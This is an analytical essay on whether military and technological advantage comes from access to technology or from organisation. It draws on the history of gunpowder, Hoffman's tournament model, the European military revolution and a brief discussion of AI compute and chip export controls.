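# Organisation or access to technology: what decides military and AI advantage

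## What the question asks and how it can be tested

Military or technological advantage is the margin by which one state, armed force or firm outperforms its rivals. Scholars of war, economics and business give two main explanations for it. One is that the leader has technology its rivals cannot get. The other is that rivals can usually get much the same technology, but the leader uses it better because of its training, doctrine, finance and command. The disagreement matters for policy because American restrictions on selling advanced computer chips to China make sense only if lacking a technology holds a rival back. A government that accepted the second explanation would work mostly on improving how its own forces and firms use the technology they have.

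The case for organisation usually begins with the observation that the inventor of a weapon often fails to keep the lead in it. Michael Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) describes how Britain's Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. The Royal Navy was then the best in the world at fighting with battleships, and it valued the carrier mainly as a way to launch aircraft that would spot for them. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in the battleship. They used the carrier as a mobile airfield, and that use changed naval war. Tanks have a similar history. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Britain introduced them in the First World War but had lost its lead by the Second because Germany adopted them systematically.

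The same pattern appears among firms. The British company EMI employed the inventor of the CAT scanner and set up its own American factory and sales network, but competitors with stronger marketing and political skills quickly defeated it, according to Kay's *Why the last shall be first and the first shall fade away* (1998).

Stories like these are weak evidence on their own, because people are more likely to retell surprising cases than ones where the inventor kept its lead. It can also be hard to say who was first. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* notes that many supposed first movers in business were not first. And some inventors lost out because they lacked the means to compete. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904 but failed to exploit electrification fully, which *Engines of power* blames on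 the country's weak electrical industry.

### Access and organisation

Access is the ability to obtain a technology or its key inputs by making, buying, copying, stealing or renting them. Organisation means the institutions, doctrine, training, finance and incentives an actor uses to turn technology into results. It includes what the political scientist Stephen Biddle calls force employment, the tactics and doctrine an army follows in using its weapons and troops.

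The five routes to a technology should be considered separately because an opponent has to block each one differently. An actor that makes a weapon itself depends on skilled people, materials and machine tools, so a rival can hurt it by withholding the tools. An actor that buys a weapon needs a seller's consent, and an export ban blocks the sale. An actor that copies a weapon needs only an example to take apart or a published description, and no ban can undo a sale already made. The copy may still fail, though. Gilli and Gilli (2018) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that the growing complexity of weapons has made imitation much harder. An opponent can defend against theft with physical and digital security.

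A renter can use something without possessing it, but the owner can end the arrangement at any moment. Renting matters a good deal for computing, though it mattered little for rifles. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) says that strategic interests may come to shape who gets to use data centres and AI systems, which the market has mostly decided so far.

A determined state uses several routes at once to acquire technology. According to MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), China's armed forces put most of their technical effort into inventions from elsewhere, which they acquire by reverse engineering, purchase and the theft of intellectual property. Closing one route may therefore only make a state rely more on the others.

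### The same routes in AI

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer uses to turn an input into an output. Training sets these weights. Many specialised chips process enormous quantities of text or other data, often for weeks, and adjust the weights a little at each step. Running the model means using the finished weights to answer a question or do a task. Both training and running a model take processing power, called compute. Analysts often measure compute in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the processing power of a single H100, an AI chip from the American firm Nvidia.

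Some developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and rent out access to the models over the internet. Others publish the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can download and run these open-weight models. The developer cannot take back a model that others have downloaded, but it can decline to publish the next one. Developers can also copy a model by distillation, a method specific to AI in which they train one model on the outputs of a stronger one without seeing the stronger model's weights.

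Horowitz pointed out in 2018 that training needs powerful hardware, while the trained algorithm runs on far less and, being software, spreads more easily. He had in mind narrow systems, such as image recognition. One answer from a large present-day model still takes a tiny fraction of the computation used to train it, but serving millions of users, or running thousands of copies on long tasks, requires data centres of its own. A state that stole the weights of a strong model would still need many chips to make full use of them.

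How much compute matters for power is disputed. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) suggests that strategic advantage may soon depend less on scarce, highly trained people and more on abundant processing power. For example, a breakthrough in cryptography might now take half a dozen experts from different fields of mathematics. If an AI system that works through many steps unaided can attempt the same problem very cheaply, it is worth using even when each attempt has only a small fraction of the human team's chance of success. Whoever has more compute can then make more attempts.

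*The LLM Mirage* (2026) objects that adversaries need not match American compute or frontier models to do serious harm. A weapon costing thousands of dollars that reliably destroys one costing millions wears the defender down, whichever model guides it. In these passages, both papers argue from plausible mechanisms rather than measurements. One concerns scientific discovery and the other concerns relative losses on the battlefield, so compute could be decisive for discovery but secondary in battle.

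### Why "which matters more?" has no single answer

The biologist Richard Lewontin considered a question of the same form, whether genes or environment matter more. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006), a reprint of a 1974 article, he imagines two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, counting the bricks each man laid measures his contribution. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of brick would be absurd, since the wall needs both.

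Military power looks more like the second wall. The American analyst Trevor Dupuy wrote it as a product, which Lawrence (2017), in *Combat Power vs Combat Power*, sets out as

P = S × V × CEV

where P is combat power, S is the strength of the force including the effects of its weapons, V covers circumstances such as terrain, weather and air superiority, and CEV (combat effectiveness value) stands for human factors. The Dupuy Institute's *What Makes Up Combat Power?* (2017) lists what goes into that last term: training, leadership, doctrine, logistical systems and "organizational habits", along with morale, surprise and several more. The formula is less exact than it looks. Dupuy inferred the human factor from how past battles had turned out, so it soaks up whatever the other terms miss. Its multiplicative form is still a reasonable starting point, because fine weapons in the hands of an army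 that cannot use them achieve very little, and so does a superb army without weapons.

A simplified version, with circumstances left out, shows what follows. The figures below are invented for illustration and describe no real armies.

| Invented rival | Technology | Organisation | Result (the product) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| B | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| C | 12 | 5 | 60 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 20 |

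A outperforms B by two to one, and the whole margin comes from organisation, because their technology is equal. C outperforms D by three to one, and the whole margin comes from technology. Yet the same formula governs all four. To ask how much of A's 60 is due to technology makes no more sense than to ask whether a rectangle owes its area to its length or its width, an analogy in Macmillan's *A geometric analogy to heritability*. Differences between rectangles are another matter, and so are differences between rivals:

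P₁ / P₂ = (T₁ / T₂) × (O₁ / O₂)

The advantage is the technology ratio times the organisation ratio, and whichever ratio is further from one contributes more. When A faces C, C has the better technology (12 to 10) and A has the better organisation (6 to 5), so they draw. Someone who saw only the draw might conclude that neither factor mattered.

So the answer always depends on which rivals are compared. Lewontin makes this point about statistical methods that divide variation among causes. Their results depend on the mix of genes and environments in the population studied, and can change completely when that mix changes. If historians study armies that all carried similar rifles, they will find that organisation decides, because little else varied. They can infer almost nothing from that finding about a contest in which one side cannot get the key technology.

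The product is also only an approximation. It treats organisation as a fixed quality that multiplies every technology alike, whereas the Royal Navy's skill with battleships made it slower to recognise how useful carriers could be. A weapon's value can also depend on whether the enemy has it. The machine gun helped attackers when only they had it, as Horowitz notes, but when both sides had it, together with barbed wire, it helped produce the stalemate of the First World War.

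### Three comparisons

The clearest evidence that organisation matters comes from comparing rivals that have the same technology but are organised differently. In the mid-nineteenth century, every country in Europe had railways, rifles and the telegraph at around the same time, but the Prussian army was the first to work out how to combine them to move and concentrate forces quickly. Comparing one army at two dates can also provide evidence. *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* (Talmadge, 2013) examines Saddam Hussein's Iraq, which had organised its army to prevent coups and which scholars treat as a standard example of wasted resources. In the later years of the Iran-Iraq War of 1980–1988, that army could fight quite effectively, and Talmadge attributes the change to Saddam's altered view of the threats he faced. Iraq imported arms throughout the war, so its technology was not entirely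 constant, but the comparison still rules out the idea that an army's equipment determines how well it fights.

Talmadge's *Explaining Military Effectiveness* also distinguishes fighting well from winning. A well-run army can lose to a much larger one, so victory is a poor measure of organisation.

Testing the effect of access requires the opposite comparison, between rivals with similar organisation and different technology. Such pairs are harder to find, partly because organisation is hard to observe. Analysts are tempted to infer its quality from the result, which makes the argument circular. Horowitz admits this risk for explanations based on military culture, since it can be hard to tell whether an organisation is able to adopt a technology until it has tried. To avoid circularity, analysts need evidence of quality from before the result, such as how an army trained or whom it promoted.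 AI developers may offer better pairs than armies do, since several of them do similar work with very different amounts of compute. Comparing them could show how far research skill makes up for a shortage of chips.

The remaining comparison measures how long a rival needs to catch up. *The Race for Military Dominance* gives examples of short intervals. France matched the Prussian needle gun, an early breech-loading rifle, less than four years after the battle of Königgrätz in 1866, Germany matched the British battleship Dreadnought in three years, and the Soviet Union matched the American atomic bomb in four. The essay concludes that advantage goes to whoever makes the best use of widely available tools. But the intervals depend on the starting date. Prussia had adopted the needle gun in the 1840s, and counting from then gives a lead of about two decades.

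Leads also vary widely in length. *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage* contrasts the long American lead in stealth aircraft with the short-lived advantage of early-warning radar, and looks for the cause in political context, industrial base, secrecy and the integration of the technology into a wider system. Some of these factors concern access and some concern organisation, so we cannot tell from the length of a lead alone which of the two was responsible.

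It helps to measure separately how long a rival takes to get the technology and how long it takes to use it as well as the leader does. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) does something close to this for 25 major civilian technologies in 139 countries over two centuries. For a given technology, the curves of use over time have much the same shape from country to country. A curve is shifted to the right if the technology arrived late, and downwards if the country used it less intensively once it had arrived. The average delay was 42 years, and non-Western countries used what they had adopted at 47 per cent of the Western intensity.

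Over the two centuries, the gap between Western and non-Western countries in when technologies arrived narrowed, while the gap in how intensively they were used widened. In a growth model, these trends account for about three quarters of the widening in the income gap between the two groups from 1820 to 2000. Late arrival mattered in the nineteenth century, and less intensive use drove the divergence in the twentieth.

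The two economists' work shows that access to a technology and full use of it can move in opposite directions for a century or more. Poor organisation may explain thin use in the modern period, but taxes, a lack of credit or missing complements (cars need roads) may equally explain it, and the economists say they do not try to explain why use diverged.

### When organisation produces access

All three comparisons treat access and organisation as separate, but access often results from earlier organisation. A well-run state founds universities, raises loans and builds factories, which give it technology later. Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory also separates the two, holding that a state needs both money and organisational flexibility to adopt a military innovation, but the money also depends partly on how well the state was organised earlier.

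*Measuring National Power in the Postindustrial Age* (Tellis, Bially and colleagues, 2000), a handbook for American army intelligence, argues that institutions must produce a country's resources and then depend on those resources themselves. Embarrassment over earlier measures partly prompted the handbook. Most indexes that added up material assets had ranked both the Soviet Union and Iraq as significant powers shortly before the Soviet Union collapsed and Iraq proved ineffectual in war.

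Access and organisation are also hard to separate within single weapons programmes. *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2014, attributes improvements in the quality of Chinese weapons to better domestic manufacturing combined with foreign technology, bought or stolen. A stolen design is of little use to a factory that cannot work to the tolerances it requires. Whether that factory's skill counts as access or organisation depends partly on how the terms are defined.

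Suppose two invented rivals, C and D, are equally well organised today, but C has the advantage because its technology is better. Suppose also that C ran better laboratories and arms factories than D for the previous thirty years, and that D has only recently reformed. Technology explains C's lead if we compare the rivals only as they are today, while organisation explains it if we include the previous thirty years. Both explanations are correct for the period they cover.

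One remedy is to count as access whatever each side could obtain when the contest began, and to treat how it came by that access as a separate question. A better one, where such cases exist, is to study contests in which an outsider cut off one side's access to the technology for reasons that had little to do with how well that side was organised. Export controls come fairly close to this, but governments aim them at the rivals they think most capable. Neither remedy works well over long periods. In a war of a few months, each side fights mostly with what it already has. But gunpowder took several centuries to remake armies, and in that time a state's institutions can both create its technology and be reshaped by it.

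## Gunpowder in Europe and Asia: why its inventors did not keep the lead

Gunpowder is a mixture of saltpetre, charcoal and sulphur that burns fast enough to drive a projectile out of a tube. The earliest known formula comes from a Chinese work that probably dates from the 800s, according to *Firearms* (Chase 2003). Chinese armies soon used the mixture in flamethrowers, rockets, bombs and mines, and developed the gun under the Song dynasty (960–1279). A sculpture in Sichuan from the 1100s appears to show a figure with a gun, and archaeologists have found a gun in Manchuria from the 1200s. There is no solid evidence of guns in Europe before the 1300s. Yet in the First Opium War of 1839–1842, a fairly small British force with better ships and guns repeatedly beat Chinese armies on their own coast.

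### How quickly guns spread

China did not have guns to itself for long. The dates below follow Chase.

| Region or people | Had guns by | Got them from |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1100s or 1200s | own invention |
| Europe | first half of the 1300s | China, by an uncertain route |
| Korea | 1300s | China |
| Arabs | 1300s | Europe, directly or indirectly |
| Turks, Iranians, Indians | 1400s at the latest | Europe, directly or indirectly |
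| Japan | 1540s | Portuguese visitors |

Some of these dates are disputed. A few historians of India, for example, think the Mongols brought gunpowder devices there well before guns arrived from the west. But it is fairly certain that China had guns for at most two centuries before Europe did, and that by 1500 most large states in Eurasia had them too.

Making guns took skill in chemistry and metalworking, because impure powder will not explode and a weak barrel bursts. Chase finds that skill in four regions: Europe, the Middle East, India and East Asia. In sub-Saharan Africa and the Americas, some peoples learned to use firearms very well but still depended on outsiders for guns and powder. Access mattered a great deal to them, but it can't explain much about the differences among the four regions, which could all make their own guns and powder.

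Those differences were large by the 1500s, when the Chinese met foreign guns and found them far better than their own. A Chinese military manual of 1644 ranked the Ottoman musket first and the European one second. The Japanese, who had never seen a gun before the 1540s, eventually made better ones than the Chinese too. Because several latecomers overtook the inventors, it is hard to attribute the change to something unique to European culture. General European superiority in technology doesn't explain it either. Chase points out that European guns had pulled ahead of all but the Ottomans' by the early 1500s, and that few historians believe Europe had the better technology overall in the two centuries before that.

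### Hoffman's tournament

The most popular explanation is that Europe was divided among rulers who fought one another constantly and so had to look for better weapons. Chase objects that nearly every other region that could make guns was also at war most of the time, the main exception being Japan after 1615. Hoffman (2012), in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, agrees that competition alone is not enough. To explain what kind of competition improves weapons, he uses a model of a tournament, in which contestants spend resources to win a prize that only one of them can take.

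Two rulers consider fighting over a prize worth P to each. The prize can be territory, trade, glory or victory over enemies of the faith. It goes to the winning ruler, while the rulers' subjects bear most of the suffering. A ruler who chooses to fight must first pay a fixed cost, b, for such things as a fleet, arsenals and a tax administration. He then chooses the quantity, z, of men, ships and guns to mobilise. Each unit has a political cost, c, because heavier taxes and conscription can provoke elites to resist or peasants to revolt. The ruler who can mobilise more easily has political cost c₁ and his rival has c₂, so c₁ ≤ c₂.

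Each ruler's chance of winning equals his share of everything the two mobilise. The first ruler's expected gain is therefore

P × z₁ / (z₁ + z₂) − c₁z₁ − b

and the second ruler's has the same form. Each picks the z that gives him the largest expected gain, taking the other's choice into account. If C stands for c₁ + c₂, the first ruler ends up mobilising Pc₂/C² and the second Pc₁/C². Together they mobilise P/C, which is the model's figure for total military spending.

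Whether there is a war at all depends on the second ruler, who finds it more costly to raise resources. He wins with probability c₁/C, and after paying for everything he expects to gain P(c₁/C)² − b. He fights only if that is not negative, which gives the condition for war:

P ≥ b(1 + c₂/c₁)²

The examples below use invented figures, with P = 100 and b = 10 throughout.

| Political costs (c₁, c₂) | Prize needed for war | War? | Total spending (P/C) |
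|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 40 | yes | 50 |
| 1 and 3 | 160 | no | none |
| 4 and 4 | 40 | yes | 12.5 |

In the first case, the rulers are evenly matched and can both raise resources easily, so they fight and spend heavily. In the second, the weaker ruler would win only one time in four. His expected winnings of 25 would not cover the 18.75 he would spend on mobilising plus the fixed cost of 10, so he stays out and the stronger ruler takes the prize without a fight. In the third, the rulers are also evenly matched, but both have trouble raising resources. They fight as readily as the first pair, and each bears the same political cost of 25 but raises only a quarter of the forces.

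The last step links spending to better weapons. Hoffman assumes that rulers learn by doing, so each unit of resources they put into war gives them another chance to stumble on an improvement. The best of fifty tries will usually beat the best of twelve, and rulers who don't fight get no tries. They also learn only about the weapons they use, so an emperor who spends his money on horse archers doesn't learn how to improve guns.

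Hoffman expanded the argument into a book, *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* In a review of it, Eloranta (2016) lists four conditions that Europe needed: frequent war, high military spending, the use and improvement of gunpowder weapons, and few obstacles to military innovation. The list does not treat simply having guns as something that set Europe apart. The model assumes that all rulers started with much the same technology and explains why some of them improved it faster.

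### The evidence for the model

By Hoffman's figures, the main European powers were at war about 71 per cent of the time between 1550 and 1600, and about 43 per cent of the time in the first half of the 1700s. China fought foreign enemies about 56 per cent of the time between 1500 and 1799, slightly more than France or England did. That comparison is the best reason to doubt that the amount of war explains the outcome.

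The difference in money was much larger. In 1776 the English paid about 180 grams of silver per head in taxes, the French about 61 and the Chinese about 8. Early modern European governments typically spent 40 to 80 per cent of their budgets directly on armies and navies, and even a palace like Versailles took only a tiny part of French state revenue.

Hoffman collected prices to find out whether all this spending improved weapons. In England, France and Germany, the prices of cannon and handguns fell over several centuries relative to the prices of other goods, and also relative to the wages and materials that went into making them. Gunmakers must therefore have learned to produce more with the same labour and materials. Prices alone probably understate the progress, since later guns were usually better as well as cheaper. The rate of successful fire per French infantryman also rose at least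 sixfold between 1600 and 1750, thanks to flintlocks, paper cartridges, and bayonets that let musketeers replace pikemen. The Asian prices that Hoffman found suggest that guns cost more there relative to food, but there are too few of them to be strong evidence.

He then uses the model to explain why each of the other regions fell behind. China was so much larger than its settled neighbours that few of them could hope to beat it, as in the second row of the table. The enemies who kept fighting it were mostly nomads from the steppe, and the Chinese learned little about guns from those wars. China's emperors also taxed lightly, partly because they could not closely monitor tax collectors across such a large empire.

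Japan fits this explanation well at first. In the civil wars of the 1500s its warlords were well matched, and they took up guns quickly and improved them. Then the Tokugawa family unified the country and had nobody left to fight at home. War abroad would have required a navy, which was a large fixed cost for a ruler whose position was already secure. The Japanese largely stopped developing guns.

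India was at war almost constantly in the 1700s, and its rulers bought new European guns and hired European officers to train their troops. Hoffman thinks these rulers had great difficulty raising revenue, and that succession quarrels within ruling families made the prize less secure. India roughly fits the third row of the table, with frequent war but too little money to fund it.

The Ottomans kept up with western Europe for longer. In his account, they later fell behind because their central government collected far less revenue per head than its European rivals, and because some of their wars, such as galley fighting in the Mediterranean and campaigns on the eastern frontier, gave them less scope to improve guns.

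The model explains all of these cases, but it can do so in many ways. If a region fell behind, the cause could be a small prize, a high fixed cost, a high political cost, mismatched rivals or the wrong kind of enemy, and nobody has measured P or b for any early modern ruler. Tax revenue per head is only indirect evidence of political cost, since China's emperors may have collected little because collecting more was dangerous or because they felt no need for more. The price evidence is more convincing, because Hoffman gathered it without first deciding which region had which costs. Eloranta finds the argument persuasive on the whole, but he thinks Hoffman gives too little attention to whether rulers financed wars with taxes or loans, since cheap borrowing from domestic merchants became a huge advantage at the end of the 1700s. He also thinks the role of natural resources such as coal is hard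 to dismiss.

### Long parity with China

The historian Tonio Andrade thinks European guns did not pull steadily away from China's after about 1500. Imperial & Global Forum's *The Gunpowder Age* (2016), a review of his book of that title, describes a small first divergence in the late 1400s, when European armies introduced what he calls the classic gun, which had a longer barrel and fired iron balls. The great divergence came only in the middle of the 1700s and in the 1800s. For much of the time in between, he argues, China and the European powers were close to equal. If European rulers had been learning faster than everyone else since about 1500, one would expect the gap to have widened steadily.

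Copying explains a good part of this. Chinese forces fought Portuguese ships off the southern coast in the early 1520s, and within a few years Chinese foundries were making their own versions of the Portuguese breech-loading guns. A century later they copied heavier guns from Dutch and English ships. Some founders improved on these guns by casting a bronze barrel around an iron core.

Andrade explains the timing with the historian Arnold Toynbee's idea of challenge and response. States improve their weapons when they face dangerous enemies and let them stagnate when they don't. After the Qing dynasty destroyed the Zunghars, the last great power of the steppe, in the 1750s, China had few serious enemies for about eighty years. European states fought some of their largest wars in that period and were beginning to apply mathematics and experiment to gunnery. The smaller divergence of the late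 1400s also has a more local explanation. Chinese city walls were very thick and filled with rammed earth, so early cannon could do little to them. Europe's stone walls were thinner, which gave gunmakers there a good reason to build bigger guns.

This is less of a problem for Hoffman than it may seem, since China could have benefited from Europe's tournament without taking part in it. But it changes what follows from his model, because a rival that could capture a gun and cast a copy got much of the benefit of the learning that European rulers paid for over two centuries. Better organisation in Europe produced better guns, but these gave Europe a lasting lead over China only once the Chinese had stopped copying them. By the mid-1800s copying had also become harder, because building a steamship with modern guns required an engineering industry.

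### Enemies on horseback

Chase puts the difference down to the kind of enemy each region faced, because early firearms were of little use against the nomads of the steppe and the desert. De Re Militari's *Firearms*, a review of his book, gives three reasons for this in China's case: early guns were virtually useless on horseback, China could not maintain infantry mobile enough to deal with light cavalry, and nomads had few towns or fortresses for cannon to batter down. Chinese generals who preferred horses and bows to guns on the nomad frontier therefore chose sensibly.

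Geography fits Chase's argument quite well. Only western Europe and Japan faced no threat from nomads, and guns developed fastest there. Russia and the Ottoman empire faced nomads to the east and other kinds of enemies to the west, and they developed guns more slowly. China, India and most of the Middle East worried chiefly about nomads and tended to neglect guns. Chase does not claim that the threat from nomads explains everything, and it plainly cannot explain Japan after unification.

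However, the idea is hard to test, because there are only about six regions to compare and they differ in many other ways. The Ottomans also fit it poorly, since they had a nomad frontier, yet a Chinese expert in 1644 thought their muskets were better than Europe's. Muskets were only one part of an arsenal, but the ranking at least suggests that a state with a western front could overcome any handicap from its eastern one.

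If Chase is even partly right, military advantage depends not only on access and organisation but also on whether a weapon is useful against a state's main enemy. China in the 1400s had guns and one of the best-organised governments in the world, but it had little use for better guns against the nomads it feared most. Hoffman's model allows for this by assuming that rulers learn only about the weapons they use, and his account of China relies on Chase's point about the nomads as well as on low taxes.

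### The Ottomans as a test of organisation

The historian Gábor Ágoston used the Ottoman archives to study how the empire obtained its weapons. His *Guns for the Sultan* (2005) draws on records of raw materials and production to dispute the older view that the Ottomans fell behind because Islam made them hostile to new technology. His *Firearms and Military Adaptation* (2014) describes the Ottomans as flexible and pragmatic, adapting and improving the weapons they acquired. They were also self-sufficient in making weapons and munitions.

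Ágoston credits Ottoman victories to good intelligence, resourceful leaders, large and disciplined professional armies, better supply, and the combined use of field artillery and infantry firepower, as well as to guns themselves. Individual battles support his view. The Mamluks also had gunpowder weapons when the Ottomans conquered Egypt in 1516–1517, but defectors told the Ottomans the Mamluks' plans before the second of the two main battles. In 1456, Sultan Mehmed II besieged Belgrade with around 50,000 men and some of the best artillery of the time, but lost to a force of about 28,000 made up largely of poorly equipped peasants.

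Ágoston's findings count against any explanation in which the Ottomans failed to get or make guns. They fit better with Hoffman, who also treats the Ottomans as competent and blames their later decline mostly on revenue. An empire can make good muskets and still lose to a rival that can pay for more of them over a longer war. Ágoston's evidence is strongest for the earlier period, and supplying an army well in the 1500s does not show that the same state could finance a much larger one in the 1700s.

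### What predicts who has which weapons

The arguments so far rest on a handful of regions and one kind of weapon. In *Rise of the war machines*, Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021) used a historical database called Seshat to look for patterns across nearly 10,000 years. They chose 35 areas around the world, each about 100 kilometres across, and followed the 373 societies that occupied them, from villages to empires. For each society, they recorded which of 46 military technologies it used, including types of weapon, armour, fortification and transport animal, and combined the results into a single score.

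They then tested which conditions in one century predicted a higher score in the next. The lag matters because advanced weapons and sophisticated government tend to appear together, which doesn't show that either leads to the other. The strongest predictor was the area's earlier score. Scores also rose with the size of the world's population, the spread of ironworking and cavalry, and closeness to the Silk Routes, the trade network that connected eastern and western Eurasia. Areas that shared a language family with well-armed societies also tended to score higher. Agricultural productivity had a smaller effect that did not hold in all of the team's checks.

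Turchin and colleagues found no detectable effect of government on military technology, but they tested it only as part of a measure of social sophistication that also included infrastructure, information systems and money. When they added that measure to their best model, its t-statistic was 0.20, and the usual minimum for distinguishing an effect from chance is about 2. The size of a society's population and territory had no detectable effect either. They conclude that military technology developed almost entirely independently of the characteristics of particular states.

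That result seems to favour access strongly, but only on the question of whether a society used a weapon on a significant scale, which is all the score records. A society on a busy trade route got new weapons, and good government did not bring them any sooner to a society far from one. This fits the early history of guns, which reached very different kinds of government within a couple of centuries. But a society with crude cannon scores the same as one with excellent cannon, so the data leave out most of what Hoffman and Andrade are trying to explain. The score also doesn't show who won. Turchin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet separate societies that adopted new weapons from societies whose conquerors brought the weapons with them. If well-governed states did much of the conquering, some of the effect of government could be mistaken for the spread of technology.

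In the Seshat data, threats from mounted nomads seem to have pushed their neighbours to develop armour, crossbows and fortifications, and the areas with the highest scores lay mostly just south of the steppe. Chase, however, thinks the same threat held back guns. Both can be right, because pressure from an enemy improves the weapons that work against that enemy, and guns did not exist for most of the 10,000 years the data cover.

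### A gun founder for hire

Guns spread easily, but to get large cannon quickly a ruler had to hire a skilled founder, and these were scarce. In 1452 a founder named Orban, probably a Hungarian, offered to work for Constantine XI, the last Byzantine emperor. Constantine wanted to keep him but could not pay what he asked or supply the materials he needed. Orban then went to the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II, who was preparing to attack Constantinople and reportedly paid him several times his asking price. Orban cast a huge bronze gun that took dozens of oxen to move and could fire only a few times a day. It and many smaller guns battered the city's walls for weeks, and the Ottomans broke in on 29 May 1453.

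The Byzantines had the chance to hire this founder before their enemy did, but they lacked the money, metal and workforce. In Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, these belong to the financial side of adopting an innovation. By 1452 the empire consisted of little more than the city and some land in Greece. The way it had been organised for centuries may have made it poor, but no financial reform could have raised enough money in the short run.

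The story also overstates Orban's importance. Denying a rival one expert does little harm when he already has others, and the Ottomans had other founders. They had also used cannon in sieges for decades before Orban arrived, and they had far more soldiers than the defenders. If Constantine had found the money to pay him, Mehmed would still have attacked, with somewhat weaker guns.

### Saltpetre

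Gunpowder was about three quarters saltpetre by weight. Saltpetre forms when bacteria break down waste in soil, and in most of Europe collecting it was slow and unpleasant. Governments gave collectors the right to dig up the floors of stables and cellars, which householders hated. In Bihar, then part of the province of Bengal, hot dry weather after the monsoon brought saltpetre to the surface in large amounts, and labour to refine it was cheap. Ships could carry it to Europe as ballast.

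British, Dutch and French companies all bought saltpetre in Bihar until Britain's East India Company won control of Bengal. In 1758, the year after his victory at Plassey, the Company's commander Robert Clive obtained a monopoly of the saltpetre trade from the new ruler he had helped to install. The Dutch and French companies then depended on what the British were willing to sell them. Britain controlled the best source of a material its rivals needed to fight, and it had the strongest navy in the world to enforce that control.

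France ran short of powder during the Seven Years' War (1756–1763). In 1775 its finance minister, Turgot, moved powder-making from the private contractors who had run it badly to a new state agency, the Régie des Poudres. One of its directors was the chemist Antoine Lavoisier. The agency improved refining, encouraged artificial saltpetre beds and relied less on forced searches of people's homes. The powder was good, and French production roughly doubled in little more than a decade.

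France soon had enough gunpowder to supply Britain's enemies. When the American colonies rebelled, they could make very little powder, and Britain had banned exports to them. In the first two and a half years of the war, about nine tenths of their powder came from abroad or was made from imported saltpetre, much of it French or shipped through French ports.

A harder test came in 1793 and 1794, when revolutionary France was at war with most of Europe and needed far more powder than the agency had ever made. The government called on citizens to scrape saltpetre from their cellars and brought people from every district to Paris for a short course in refining it. The physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot, writing in 1803, claimed that France produced twelve million pounds in nine months, when it had once struggled to make one million in a year. Biot admired the campaign, so his figures may be too high,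 but the French armies did not run out of powder.

Britain's monopoly did hurt France, which paid more for saltpetre than Britain did and had gone through one war with too little. But the French already knew how to make saltpetre, and low-grade sources of it lay under almost every French farmyard, so a government prepared to spend money and organise the work could replace the imports. This would have been much harder if French workshops had not known how to make the missing input, as is usually the case for a state cut off by a modern chokepoint.

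## European drill, fortresses and overseas conquest

Because guns had spread so widely by 1500, many historians look for the source of Europe's later power in how its armies used them. Between about 1450 and 1700, European infantry learned to fire in drilled formations, engineers built fortresses that could withstand cannon, and armies became several times larger. Rulers meanwhile built tax systems and bureaucracies that could pay for all this. Historians call these changes the military revolution and have argued for seventy years about which caused the others. If drill came first, better organisation led to bigger armies and stronger states, but if fortresses came first, a technology forced rulers to organise.

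### Four accounts of what came first

Michael Roberts, who proposed the idea in a lecture in Belfast in 1955, argued that the military revolution began with drill. Geoffrey Parker (1976), in *The "Military Revolution," 1560-1660*, sets out Roberts's argument before criticising it. In the 1590s the Dutch commander Maurice of Nassau began to replace huge squares of pikemen with thinner lines of men who fired together, and the Swedish king Gustavus Adolphus later developed the method. The new tactics required long training. Once a government had paid for that training, it made little sense to send the men home after a campaign, so armies became permanent. Generals with reliable troops could then attempt more ambitious campaigns, which required still more men, and rulers had to build an administration to pay and feed them.

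Parker objects that the Spanish army, which Roberts treats as old-fashioned, already did much of this. By the 1560s it used small, uniform companies of 120 to 150 men and trained recruits in garrisons for a year or two before sending them to war. It also routed the Swedes at Nördlingen in 1634. Large armies also appeared earlier than Roberts's account suggests. The emperor Charles V had 55,000 men at the siege of Metz in 1552, before Maurice was born, and Spain's army in the Low Countries had 86,000 in 1574, when Maurice was six.

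Parker starts instead from fortresses. In the 1400s, cannon could quickly bring down the high, thin walls of medieval towns. Italian architects responded with low, thick walls and jutting, angular bastions from which defenders could fire along every stretch of wall. Attackers could no longer batter a hole and storm the town, so they had to surround it and starve it out. Parker attributes the first big increase in army size, in the 1530s, to the number of men this took.

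But Parker doesn't think fortresses alone were enough to make armies grow. Infantry had already become cheap, since a pikeman's equipment cost little more than a week's wages. And after the 1530s armies stopped growing for about four decades, because no government could mobilise, pay and supply a larger force. Parker's figures for Spain's army rise from 150,000 men in the 1550s to 300,000 in the 1630s, then fall to 70,000 in the 1670s. By then Spain had made peace with the Dutch and the French and was short of money. The fortresses were still standing, so they evidently did not keep the army large by themselves.

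Clifford Rogers describes a series of bursts of change with slower periods between them, rather than a single starting point. The bursts came in infantry in the 1300s, siege guns in the 1400s, fortresses in the 1500s, firearms from about 1580 to 1630, and army size after 1650. Peifer takes a similar view in *Transfer of Military and Naval Technology 1325–1650*. He points out that archers and pikemen were already beating mounted knights, and rulers were already paying professional soldiers, before guns made much difference in battle.

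Jeremy Black accuses Parker of technological determinism and reverses his order of cause and effect, arguing that states that were already growing stronger could afford bigger armies. He places the most important growth between 1660 and 1710. David Parrott's research on France supports Black, because French armies did not grow significantly while the new fortresses were spreading. Peifer notes that other historians give more weight to growing populations and economies, royal ambition and American silver.

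The evidence on timing weighs against Roberts but is less clear on whether Parker or Black is right. Historians count soldiers from muster rolls and pay lists, and officers padded the pay lists with men who did not exist. Parker's and Black's explanations also fit together fairly well, because fortresses made conquest much more expensive and only some states could raise the money.

### How the countermarch worked

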